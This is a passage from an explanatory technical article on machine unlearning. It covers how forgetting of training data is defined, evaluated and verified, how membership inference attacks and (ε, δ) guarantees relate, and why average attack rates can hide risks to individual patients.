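# Evaluating and verifying machine unlearning: what a bound on attack success proves about forgetting

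## What it means for a model to forget, and two different questions about it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, preferably without retraining it from scratch. Most of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to make companies delete their personal data, and a company that has trained a model on those data in a sense holds them in the model as well as in storage. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) also mentions developers who want to remove malicious examples that an attacker slipped into the training set, or data that bias a model against a group of people.

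How far the legal right to have data deleted applies to trained models is less clear than the literature usually suggests. Nguyen and colleagues state in the abstract of their survey that regulations require data to be removed from models as well as from computer systems. But in the introduction they state that removing data from databases satisfies the regulations and falls short only on technical grounds.

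### What a record leaves behind

A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs a small random batch of examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. No weight belongs to any one example. Each adjustment also starts from the weights left by earlier ones, so an example seen early in training affects what the network learns from all later examples. Deleting the original file from a database doesn't change the weights, and nobody can look up one person's contribution to them and subtract it.

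The influence that training data leaves in a model can be large. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 diagnostic models on each of several medical datasets, giving every model the older records of a random half of the patients. They then tested the models on each patient's later records, which no model had trained on, and compared the roughly 100 models trained on that patient's older records with the roughly 100 that were not. The average effect was small, but for some records the predicted probability of a diagnosis shifted by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection of electrocardiograms, the researchers still found significant shifts on recordings made over 25 years after the patient's last training record. When they split the models at random instead, no record showed a significant difference.

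The type of model matters. On emergency-department records, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave significantly different predictions for about 94% of the training records depending on whether the patient's data had been used in training. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the figure was under 1%. Knolle and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Feldman which suggests that a model must memorise some unusual cases to predict well on data with many rare ones. If that is right, better training will not solve the problem.

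### A model that never saw the data

The usual standard for forgetting is a comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. The full training set, D, is divided into the *forget set*, D_f, which contains the data whose influence someone wants removed, and the *retain set*, D_r, which contains everything else. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The *unlearned model* is what an unlearning method produces from the original model.

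Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the batches, so two honest retrainings on the same data give two different models. The comparison therefore has to concern distributions, meaning the range of models a procedure can produce and how likely each of them is. Write A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning method. Nguyen and colleagues define *exact unlearning* by the condition that, for every set T of possible models,

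Pr[U(D, D_f, A(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D_r) ∈ T].

For example, T could be the set of all models that predict a more than 90% chance of pneumonia for a certain patient. Under exact unlearning, the unlearning method and retraining are equally likely to produce a model in T.

Retraining meets the condition trivially but requires a full training run. Other exact methods need less computation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes the best known, SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it. Splitting the data reduces accuracy because each sub-model learns from less of it.

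*Approximate unlearning* requires only that the two distributions be close. Some methods estimate how far the forget set moved the weights and move them back by that amount. Others train the model to do worse on the forget set, or fine-tune it on deliberately wrong labels. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, call unlearning strong when the weights have nearly the right distribution and weak when only the final outputs do. They warn that weak unlearning cannot guarantee anything about what remains inside the model. The most common formal version, (ε, δ)-unlearning, sets a numerical limit on how much more likely any event can be under one distribution than under the other.

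Under this standard, a model that has forgotten a patient can still diagnose that patient correctly. A retrained model may do so because, as Xu and colleagues note, other people may have supplied similar data. A method that reduces accuracy on the forget set to zero has therefore overshot the target and may have left a recognisable trace.

Exact unlearning is a property of a procedure. A single model is one draw from that procedure, and the same weights could in principle have come from either distribution. Someone who has only the model can collect evidence about where it came from, but cannot verify that the procedure meets the definition.

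### Guessing who was in the training set

Much of that evidence comes from *membership inference attacks*. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) set out the basic form, in which an attacker who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs tries to decide whether a given record was in the training set. The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident on examples they trained on. The strongest current versions turn this difference into a statistical test, which *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) explains in plain terms. The attacker trains or borrows *reference models*, uses them to estimate how confident a model usually is about the record when it has trained on it and when it has not, and checks which estimate better fits the target model's confidence.

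Every guess is right or wrong in one of two ways. Suppose someone tries an attack on 200 records, half of them from the training set:

| | Attack answers "in the training set" | Attack answers "not in the training set" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records from the training set | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| 100 records from elsewhere | 40 false positives | 60 true negatives |

This invented attack has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Its *advantage* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 30 percentage points; a coin toss has an advantage of zero. The attacker can also raise the confidence threshold for answering "in the training set", which lowers both rates. To compare attacks without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random training record gets a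 higher attack score than a random outside record. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect attack. For privacy risk, *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) gives the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as the standard measure, because it focuses on the people whom an attack can identify with confidence. "Attack success" can mean any of these measures, which are not interchangeable.

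Correctly guessing that someone's record was in the training set is sometimes harmless. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that membership is trivial when the training set is a national census, since everybody is in it. But if the data comes from an addiction treatment programme, a correct guess reveals the private fact that the person was in the programme.

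To test unlearning, one runs the attack on the forget set after unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) calls the attack's failure a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. It is not sufficient because a poor attack fails on everything. Whether it is necessary depends on what counts as failure. The attack in the table flags 40 of every 100 records that the model never saw, so it would flag many forget-set records even after a perfect retraining. Unlearning should therefore bring the rate of positive answers down to the rate that the same attack gets on retrained models.

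### How well does the method work, and has this model forgotten?

*Dual asymmetric momentum improves federated class unlearning in edge systems* reports a typical measurement of this kind. It tests methods for removing one whole class of examples in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. An attack that sees only confidence scores had an average AUC of 0.74 before unlearning, 0.57 and 0.54 after two unlearning methods, and 0.52 on retrained models. Its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 22% to 7% and 5%, compared with 3% after retraining. These figures are averages over several runs with different random seeds, and they describe what the methods tend to do against that one attacker.

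That is *evaluation*, and it works best when the tester controls everything. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), the tester can repeatedly run training and unlearning on inputs of their choice, and so knows whether each of the attack's guesses is right. Only the owner of a method, or someone with the owner's cooperation or public code, has this control.

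*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) observes that the person who asked for the deletion rarely sees the provider's training process or the internal state of the resulting model. Even with a good algorithm, someone still has to determine whether the claimed operation took place, which is called *verification*. Xue and colleagues name three parties to it: the data owner, who requests the removal; the model provider, who carries it out and returns a model; and an auditor, here called the *verifier*, who judges the result. One person can fill two of these roles, as when data owners do their own checking. *TrustErase* (2026) keeps the three roles separate. The user receives the unlearned model from the provider and passes it to a separate authority, together with a secret that belongs to the requested task. The authority certifies the unlearning if the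 model matches the secret within a preset tolerance.

Verification can look at the finished model or at the work that produced it, which makes three kinds of test in all:

| | Evaluating an algorithm | Verifying a finished model | Verifying a process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An unlearning method, over many runs | The one model that the provider delivers or serves | The computation that the provider reports |
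| Who runs the test | A developer or researcher who can repeat the training | The data owner or an outside verifier, who usually cannot | A verifier with logs or proofs from the provider |
| What the tester takes on trust | The test setting resembles real use | The tested model is the one in service, and its answers are genuine | The logs are complete, or the cryptography is sound |
| Answer | A score | Yes or no, at some threshold | Yes or no: the procedure ran |

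The columns depend on one another. Proof that a procedure ran is only as useful as the procedure itself, and finding out how well the procedure works requires an evaluation. A yes-or-no answer about a finished model generally comes from comparing a score with a threshold that somebody chose, such as the tolerance in *TrustErase*.

### How the surveys draw the line

Nguyen and colleagues draw this distinction inconsistently. In their workflow, a developer first evaluates the unlearned model on performance metrics. The model must then pass a separate verification step before anyone can issue a privacy certificate, and if it fails, a retrained model must replace it. They write that verification "can act as a certificate for an unlearned model", but in the next paragraph they describe verification metrics as serving "for evaluation only", in contrast to metrics that a developer can optimise or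 use to derive a guarantee. Their list of verification methods ranges from membership inference to cryptographic proofs, and includes a definition by Jagielski and colleagues under which a model has α-forgotten a record if a privacy attack on the record succeeds at a rate of at most α. This definition limits the success rate of one attack, which is not enough to certify that the model has forgotten the record.

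Xue and colleagues give verification a stricter form, a predicate V(w′, D_f) that takes the unlearned model w′ and the forget set D_f. It returns 1 if no leftover influence of the forget set is detectable in the model, and 0 otherwise. They sort verification methods by the evidence they use. *Behavioural* methods compare the model's responses to selected inputs with those of a model that never saw the data. *Parametric* methods compare the weights themselves, or retrace the training that produced them. These are typically more reliable, but they need access that a provider may refuse.

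The weak point of the definition is the word "detectable", because it makes the answer depend on the detector. The survey cites work by Jeon and colleagues in which the same model passes one verification criterion and fails another. So there are many predicates V, and "verified" means little unless we know which one the verifier used. Xue and colleagues also include in verification the task of quantifying how much an approximate method has forgotten, which is evaluation.

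Other papers don't separate evaluation from verification. Xu and colleagues list "empirical evaluation" under "verification mechanisms", yet rate attacks, accuracy checks and relearning time (how quickly the model relearns the deleted data) as inadequate for verification. Their formal condition for verifiability requires only that a check return different results before and after unlearning, and many changes to a model could produce that difference without much forgetting. Wang and colleagues include running time alongside membership inference in a single table of "Evaluation and Verification Metrics", although running time doesn't show whether a record is gone. *Dual asymmetric momentum improves federated class unlearning in edge systems* reports the federated figures above, which are averages over repeated runs, under a heading that begins with "Verification", but presents them as diagnostics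 and disclaims any formal guarantee.

From here on, *evaluation* means measuring how well an unlearning method performs, usually over repeated runs and with the owner's cooperation. *Verification* means deciding whether a given model, or the provider behind it, has forgotten given data. A *certificate* is a statement of forgetting that another party can rely on because it specifies the adversary, the access, the confidence level and the assumptions. The same attack can be used for both evaluation and verification, which causes much of the confusion between them.

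### One patient, one vendor

Suppose a hospital shares chest X-rays with a company that trains a diagnostic model on them. A patient later withdraws consent, and the hospital asks the company to remove that patient's records from the model. The company replies that it has done so and includes results from a test of its unlearning method. In trials with 1,000 patients, an attack tried to distinguish models that had unlearned a patient's records from models that had never seen them. The attack was right 50.25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

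An attack that guesses on 995 of the patients and is always right about the other five would get the same excellent-looking average of 50.25% (497.5 plus 5 correct answers, out of 1,000). The hospital has asked about one patient, and the average does not show which group that patient belongs to.

Such lopsided results do occur in models that have not undergone unlearning. In their patient-level study of seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues found attacks that were nearly perfect on some patients while the overall score stayed close to guessing. On a set of skin images, no patients had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with a small model, but about one in ten did with a much larger one. Underrepresented groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more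 than twice as common among those records as in the dataset overall. These figures do not measure what an unlearning method leaves behind, but they give the hospital a reason to ask for results on patients like its own, particularly if the patient has a rare condition.

Even if the vendor supplies those as well, and they are good, they describe trial models, not the model in service. Nothing in the score shows that the vendor ran the method on the model in service, or ran it on all of the patient's records. A vendor acting in good faith could miss some records, because the de-identification that protects patients also makes it hard to establish whose data a training set contains, as Knolle and colleagues point out in their work on memorisation. One overlooked X-ray in the retain set may be enough to reveal the patient's membership.

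So the hospital runs its own attack on the model in service. Suppose it uses the attack from the table above, starts out thinking the record's influence is equally likely to remain or be gone, and gets the answer "not in the training set". The attack gives that answer for 30 of 100 records that are present and 60 of 100 that are absent, so the probability that the record's influence remains falls from one half to one third. This is some evidence of forgetting, but too weak to assure the patient that the record's influence is gone.

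A stricter attack does worse for this purpose. Take the rates from the federated experiment before unlearning, a 22% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, as a stand-in for a vendor that did nothing. A positive answer would raise the chance that the record is still in the model from 50% to about 96%, but a negative answer would lower it only to 44%, because the attack misses 78% of the records that are present. An attack built to raise few false alarms can therefore give strong evidence that a vendor kept the data, but it is nearly useless for showing that a vendor deleted it. Repeating the attack on the patient's other X-rays helps less than one would hope, because the images resemble each other and the answers are not independent. Every answer also depends on a prediction that, as Zhou and colleagues stress, comes from the provider under examination.

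## Reading a bound on attack success as approximate forgetting

The hospital could learn very little about its patient from one attack on one delivered model. A developer who controls the training can instead train many models, attack all of them, and report that the attack never succeeds more often than some rate α. Whether such a bound amounts to approximate forgetting depends mostly on which attacks it covers and what the rate averages over.

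### Forgetting as the failure of one attack

When the dataset is very large, a model may train on an example early on and never again. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, asked whether an attacker can still detect such an example at the end of training. They say that a training algorithm 𝒯 (𝒜, α, k)-forgets an example z if, k training steps after 𝒯 last used z, a privacy attack 𝒜 has a success rate of at most α.

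Here 𝒜 is one particular attack, with its own knowledge and access, and α limits whichever measure of success the tester has picked. If the measure is accuracy, α = 50% means that 𝒜 does no better than chance at telling models that trained on z from models that did not. The definition applies to a training algorithm rather than to any single delivered model, so it belongs to evaluation. It also doesn't require that a model ever memorised the example, because an example that 𝒜 could never detect counts as forgotten at k = 0.

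Surveys tend to leave out parts of this definition. Nguyen and colleagues call a record "α-forgotten", omitting the attack and the number of steps from the name. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) repeats the definition in full, under the heading "Rate of Forgetting". Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, mention the strong attacks and the worst-case measurements but none of the three parameters. Xue and colleagues describe approximate unlearning as closeness to a retrained model in parameters or behaviour, with no adversary or success rate. Omitting the attack, 𝒜, is the most misleading, because a reader of "α-forgotten" will naturally take α to limit the success of attacks in general.

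Jagielski and colleagues call machine unlearning a stronger requirement than their own definition of forgetting, on the grounds that unlearning requires every possible attack to fail, whereas forgetting tolerates some success up to α. The point about tolerance holds only for exact unlearning, since approximate unlearning also tolerates some success. Their definition is still weaker than approximate unlearning because it bounds the success of one attack rather than all of them.

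### How fast the attack fails

Jagielski and colleagues tried to measure forgetting in a near-worst case. They built a small set of examples that a model can get right only by memorising them, and trained one model with these examples and one without. They then continued training both models on ordinary data and ran the attack at intervals. In some experiments they inserted the examples at a single point in training, and in others they mixed them into the dataset for a while and then removed them.

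The set-up is directly relevant to unlearning because continuing to train on the retain set is about the simplest unlearning method. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier work by Graves and others had found this too slow to be useful, but that finding was limited to small datasets.

The image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model trained for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, of about 5,000 steps each. At epoch 50, it trained on a batch containing the special examples, repeated ten times. The attacker was strong, with access to a copy of the model saved before the insertion. Its *precision*, the share of its positive answers that were right, stayed very high for many epochs and took ten epochs to fall to about 65%.

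That 65% is precision at a false positive rate of 10%, though it is easy to misread as accuracy. If half the cases are positive, it implies a true positive rate of about 18.6% and an accuracy of only 54%. The same result could therefore be reported as α = 65% or α = 54%.

For speech and text, the researchers inserted *canaries*, made-up secrets drawn at random from a large pool, and measured *exposure*, a logarithmic score for how high the model ranks the true secret within the pool. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition model trained on the LibriSpeech recordings, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them. After 10,000 more training steps, exposure was 5.6, which makes the secrets about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the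 model had never seen. In a language model trained on C4, a collection of web text, exposure started at about 2 and fell to the guessing level of 1 within at most 10,000 steps. That model had 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

How quickly an example is forgotten depends heavily on the example. On ImageNet, precision for examples repeated ten times took roughly 20,000 steps to drop below 70%, and was still higher then than precision for examples inserted once was after only 200 steps. Photographs that are difficult for a fully trained model were also forgotten more slowly than easy ones. The training schedule cut the size of all updates tenfold at epoch 60, and examples inserted just before the cut persisted much longer than those inserted just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite them. A value of k measured on typical examples may therefore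 be far too small for a record of a rare disease or a record with many copies.

### Training that does not forget

Jagielski and colleagues also built two cases in which the attack keeps working. One uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters. The data fall into three natural clusters, but the algorithm is limited to two, so it merges the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single outlier determines which neighbour, and adding more data later does not reverse the choice. An attack on that outlier had 97% accuracy and perfect precision.

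The other case matters more for reading a bound. Jagielski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on small images of clothing, with the batches in a fixed order. An attacker who knows the whole training set and the order can rerun the training with and without an example and check which result matches. For examples from epoch 5, this attacker was still right 97% of the time after 95 epochs, and the researchers attribute the missing 3% to small unavoidable variations in the hardware. For an attacker without that knowledge, success fell steadily as training went on. How much the same training procedure forgets an example therefore depends on the attack used to measure it.

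On this account, randomness that the attacker doesn't know protects the early examples. Jagielski and colleagues support this with a proof for a toy problem, using gradient descent to estimate the mean of normally distributed data. If the algorithm draws its data at random, a standard measure of the difference between two runs that started with different examples shrinks in proportion to 1/k. They also acknowledge that their experiments cannot prove that forgetting happened. They see no reason why the trends would not hold against stronger attacks, and some of their attackers already know more than a realistic one would. That is a fair expectation for the trends, but a better attack could still raise the specific value of α.

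### A definition that covers every attack

(ε, δ)-unlearning removes the dependence on a chosen attack. In the version that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use, both of these must hold for every set R of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ R] + δ

Pr[retrained model ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model ∈ R] + δ

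If ε = 0.6 and δ = 0, an outcome with a 10% chance under retraining can have at most an 18.2% chance after unlearning, because e^ε is about 1.82. A nonzero δ raises this limit by the same amount for every outcome, so an outcome that could never happen under retraining can happen with probability up to δ after unlearning. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are the same, which is exact unlearning.

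The definition takes its form from *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one example can change the distribution of trained models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes using "untraining" for what the definition describes and keeping "unlearning" for a different problem.

The condition must hold for every set R of models. An attack that takes a model and outputs "unlearned" or "retrained" is mathematically a choice of R, the set of models for which it outputs "unlearned". The condition therefore covers every such attack, including those that nobody has invented yet and those that no computer could run. A definition can also cover fewer attacks. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) borrows from cryptography and considers only adversaries with realistic computing power.

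| Statement | Attacks it covers | What they must fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| (𝒜, α, k)-forgetting | The attack 𝒜 | Succeed at a rate above α, k steps after the example's last use |
| Computational unlearning | Every attack that runs in feasible time | Tell the unlearned model from a control model with more than a negligible advantage |
| (ε, δ)-unlearning | Every attack, however much computing it needs | Get both error rates below limits that ε and δ set |

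### Which reference, and for whose data

Guarantees stated with the same symbols, ε and δ, can mean different things, partly because they may compare the unlearned model with different reference models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning algorithm, with nothing to delete, rather than a plain retrained model. The paper's training procedure has no randomness, so retraining gives one fixed model, while its unlearning method adds random noise. Anyone could therefore tell an unlearned model from a plain retrained one, however thorough the unlearning was. Adding the same kind of noise to both models makes the comparison meaningful.

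But the change of reference also changes what the guarantee means. A method that ignores its input and always returns the same useless model passes the test of Pandey and colleagues with ε = δ = 0, because both sides of the comparison are identical, and it fails the test against plain retraining. The first result is correct as a privacy statement, because the model leaks nothing about the deleted data, but it doesn't mean that the model resembles a retrained one. This is why Pandey and colleagues add a separate requirement on accuracy.

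Definitions also differ in which datasets and forget sets the guarantee covers. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, and point out that this is weaker than the usual definition. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines both a version for a fixed dataset and forget set and one that must hold uniformly for all of them. It measures closeness by Rényi divergence, from which an (ε, δ) bound follows by a standard conversion. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) adds an on-average version, in which the probabilities are also taken over a random choice of training data and forget set.

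The version with fixed data would be enough for the hospital's patient, provided that somebody established it for the dataset and records in question. The uniform version covers the patient without that check. The on-average version can hold and still fail for this patient. The guarantee from Pandey and colleagues is in between. It has to hold for all forget sets up to a certain size, but may fail altogether with a small probability φ over the draw of the dataset.

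Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and people may make them because of what a model has revealed about them. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) covers successive deletions only if they do not depend on earlier outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend a guarantee to requests that do depend on them, with somewhat worse parameters, if the system reveals its internal randomness only in a differentially private way. That paper writes its guarantees as (α, β, γ), where α corresponds to ε and is not an attack rate.

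None of these versions protects people whose data remains in the dataset. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* states that the definition treats the forget set as private and everything else as public. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show that, for certain tasks that are safe without deletions, an attacker who controls only a few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions, even though the provider does exactly what perfect retraining would do.

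### From a guarantee to a ceiling on attacks

Suppose a tester flips a fair coin and hands the attacker either an unlearned model or a retrained one. Let R be the set of models that the attacker calls "unlearned". The true positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that an unlearned model falls in R, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a retrained one does. The definition immediately gives

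TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, so this is the same as

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

The definition also applies to the models outside R, which the attacker calls "retrained". A retrained model lands there with probability 1 − FPR and an unlearned one with probability FNR, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, or

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Triantafillou and colleagues adapt this pair of inequalities from a known result on differential privacy. Together they mean that no attacker can make both error rates small at once if ε and δ are small. Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). Balanced accuracy, which is the attacker's accuracy when both kinds of model are equally likely, equals 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2. Therefore

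balanced accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε).

With δ = 0, the ceiling is 64.6% (1.822/2.822) for ε = 0.6, 73.1% for ε = 1, and 95.3% for ε = 3, which is barely a limit. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can be at most 1.8%, 2.7% and 20%, respectively.

The 64.6% ceiling is close to the 65% precision from the ImageNet experiment, and Jagielski and colleagues remark that differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.6 would permit their result. When δ = 0 and both cases are equally likely, precision has the same ceiling as balanced accuracy, because TPR can be at most e^ε times FPR. A guarantee of ε = 0.6 would therefore keep precision from going much above 65%, but a procedure that shows 65% under one attack may still have no guarantee.

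The ceiling is also specific to one guessing game, in which the attacker has to say whether a *model* is unlearned or retrained. Many tests of unlearning use another game, in which the attacker gets an unlearned model and has to say whether a *record* comes from the forget set or from data that the model never saw. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) proves a ceiling for that game as well, and the permitted advantage is twice as large. The factor of two comes from swapping the roles of the two groups of records. The model that has unlearned one group is close to a model retrained without either group, and so is the model that has unlearned the other, so the two unlearned models can be twice as far from each other as each is from the retrained model. With ε = 0.6 and δ = 0, the ceiling on accuracy rises from 64.6% to 79.1%. Converting between an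 attack score and ε therefore requires knowing which game the score comes from.

### From an attack back to a guarantee

In practice people usually want to go the other way. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) observes that most current work tests (ε, δ)-unlearning empirically and doesn't prove it, and *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) finds the same in its survey. Solving the two inequalities for ε gives the formula that Triantafillou and colleagues use:

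ε ≥ the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

An attack's measured success gives only a lower bound on ε. If an attack has a balanced accuracy of 55% and δ = 0, then ε is at least ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, but it could be 5, or even infinite, if a better attack exists. The same experiment may also support a higher lower bound, because balanced accuracy combines the two error rates into one number. In the ImageNet experiment, an accuracy of 54% puts ε at 0.17 or more, while the underlying error rates (a TPR of 18.6% at an FPR of 10%) put it at 0.62 or more. Rates estimated from a limited number of runs also have sampling error.

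Attack success gives a lower bound on how much a model retains, and that bound can be well below the truth. Tu and colleagues ran four published membership inference attacks on ordinary image classifiers that still contained all the data to be forgotten. On their quality scale, where 1 means that no attack has any advantage, these models scored 0.587, so the attacks had an advantage of about 41 percentage points even though the records were fully present. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks. To guard against weak attacks, Triantafillou and colleagues try many on each example and keep the strongest.

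If someone could prove that no attack has a balanced accuracy above 55%, the bound would guarantee approximate unlearning. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Since every event is a possible attack, this is also the largest advantage that any attack can have. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, write it as a maximum over all possible tests. An accuracy of 55% is an advantage of 0.10, so the distance is at most 0.10. The probability of any event then differs by at most 0.10 between the two distributions, which is the definition of (0, 0.1)-unlearning.

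A bound of α on attack success can count as approximate forgetting if it limits the balanced accuracy with which any possible attack can tell unlearned models from retrained ones, for the dataset and forget set in question. Such a bound gives (0, 2α − 1)-unlearning.

Even then, the guarantee may protect patients less than it seems to. Suppose a vendor's software returns a properly retrained model nine times out of ten, but one time in ten returns the original model, with the patient's record still in it and easy to detect. The best attack calls a model "unlearned" only when it finds the record. It has a true positive rate of 10% and no false positives, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. The vendor can truthfully state that no attack exceeds 55% balanced accuracy, even though one patient in ten is fully exposed. Raising ε can't account for these failures, because the record never shows up in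 a retrained model and e^ε times zero is zero, so δ must be at least 0.1.

Accuracy is a poor measure of small values of δ. Tu and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their experiments on differential privacy. To get a δ that small from a bound on accuracy alone, one would have to show that no attack is more than 50.0005% accurate.

### Averages over people and over training runs

Most published attack rates are averages over many examples, which can hide even more. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 10,000 forgotten examples, testing each once on an unlearned model and once on a retrained model. The attack recognises 100 of the examples in the unlearned models and raises no false alarms on the retrained ones. Its true positive rate is 1% and its true negative rate is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50.5%.

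Judged by accuracy, this looks like nearly perfect forgetting. But because the false positive rate is zero, the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ reduces to δ ≥ 0.01 for any ε. Another attack with a true positive rate of 50.5% and a false positive rate of 49.5% has the same accuracy, yet is consistent with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0. The first attack identifies 100 people with certainty, whereas the second never identifies anyone with certainty.

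The figure of 0.01 is an average over examples, and the same accuracy of 50.5% can hide different risks to individual examples. The attack might recognise the same 100 examples every time someone repeats the training and the unlearning. Its true positive rate for each of those examples is then 100%, so no guarantee with δ below 1 can hold for any of them. It might instead recognise a random 100 each time, which would give every example a 1% risk of being recognised.

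The (ε, δ) definition with fixed data concerns the risk to a given forget set, so its probabilities come only from the randomness of training and unlearning. To estimate them for one person's record, a tester has to train and unlearn repeatedly and look at that record each time. Triantafillou and colleagues do this for the unlearning competition they organised, and compute a separate ε for each forgotten example, partly because two methods with a similar overall ε can behave very differently on individual examples. The 65% from ImageNet, by contrast, comes from a batch of inserted examples in three trials, and doesn't show how the risk is spread within the batch.

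Average attack results can disprove a guarantee that covers every example, but they can't establish one. If TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ holds for each example, it also holds for the averages, so averages that violate it prove that the guarantee fails for at least one example. Averages that satisfy it can still hide such failures. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that an attack tailored to each example was substantially more accurate than the usual baseline attack, and that unlearning increased the privacy risk for some examples. The paper questions whether a method that consistently harms a small group should count as successful. It is hard to see how it could if people requested deletion to protect their privacy.

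### Trade-off curves

Every measure so far, whether an accuracy or a pair (ε, δ), summarizes a curve. An attacker who accepts more false positives can have fewer false negatives. The *trade-off curve* gives, for each false positive rate (FPR), the lowest false negative rate (FNR) that any attack can reach. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, the curve is the line FNR = 1 − FPR, which guessing achieves. The further the curve dips below that line, the more an attacker can learn.

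Pandey and colleagues build their definition of certified unlearning on this curve. They choose a reference curve f and require that the true curve never falls below it. The (ε, δ) definition corresponds to one choice of f, the highest of

0, 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR, and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

These are the two inequalities from before, solved for FNR. The curve consists of straight segments, with a corner where they meet.

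Their own proposal is a smooth alternative, the *Gaussian* version. It considers an attacker who sees a single number from a bell curve of standard width and must decide whether the curve is centred on 0 or on ε. A method passes if telling its unlearned models from the reference models is at least as hard as that. This test suits certified methods because they usually work by adding noise, and in models with very many parameters a broad class of noise-adding methods comes to behave like this simple problem. Pandey and Kulkarni give the total variation distance as 2Φ(ε/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable lies below x. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore Φ(ε/2). With ε = 0.6 that is 61.8%, compared with 64.6% for the ordinary definition with δ = 0. A certificate that states only "ε = 0.6" is ambiguous because ε measures a different quantity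 in each definition.

The curves also show how much a bound on accuracy leaves open. All three guarantees below limit every attack to a balanced accuracy of 55%:

| Guarantee | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0)-unlearning | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Gaussian, with the centres 0.25 apart | 1.9% | 0.23% |
| (0, 0.1)-unlearning | 11% | 10.1% |

An attacker who insists on near certainty can thus identify about 80 times as many people under the last guarantee as under the first.

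The ε bound can fail with probability greater than δ, as the Gaussian row shows, although *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes δ as an upper limit on that probability. The description fits the vendor whose software breaks down one time in ten. Two bell curves with centres 0.25 apart also satisfy (0, 0.1)-unlearning, but about 55% of the models that such a method produces are slightly likelier under unlearning than under retraining. The bound with ε = 0 therefore fails more than half the time, each time by a little. The same curves also satisfy (0.6, δ)-unlearning with a δ of only about 0.001. A reader who sees only the pair (0, 0.1) cannot know whether the method occasionally fails badly or leaves a faint trace in every model.

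The choice of curve can even change whether an algorithm is judged adequate. Pandey and colleagues study a method that corrects the original model with one or more Newton steps (updates that use the curvature of the training loss) and then adds noise. They consider models with about as many parameters as training examples. For this setting, an earlier analysis under an older definition found that removing even a single example while keeping the model accurate takes at least two steps. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step is enough under the Gaussian definition.

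## Measuring how well an unlearning method forgets

For most neural networks, nobody can calculate how often an attack on a forgotten example will succeed, so testers have to find out by experiment. A developer who controls the training can do this in five steps:

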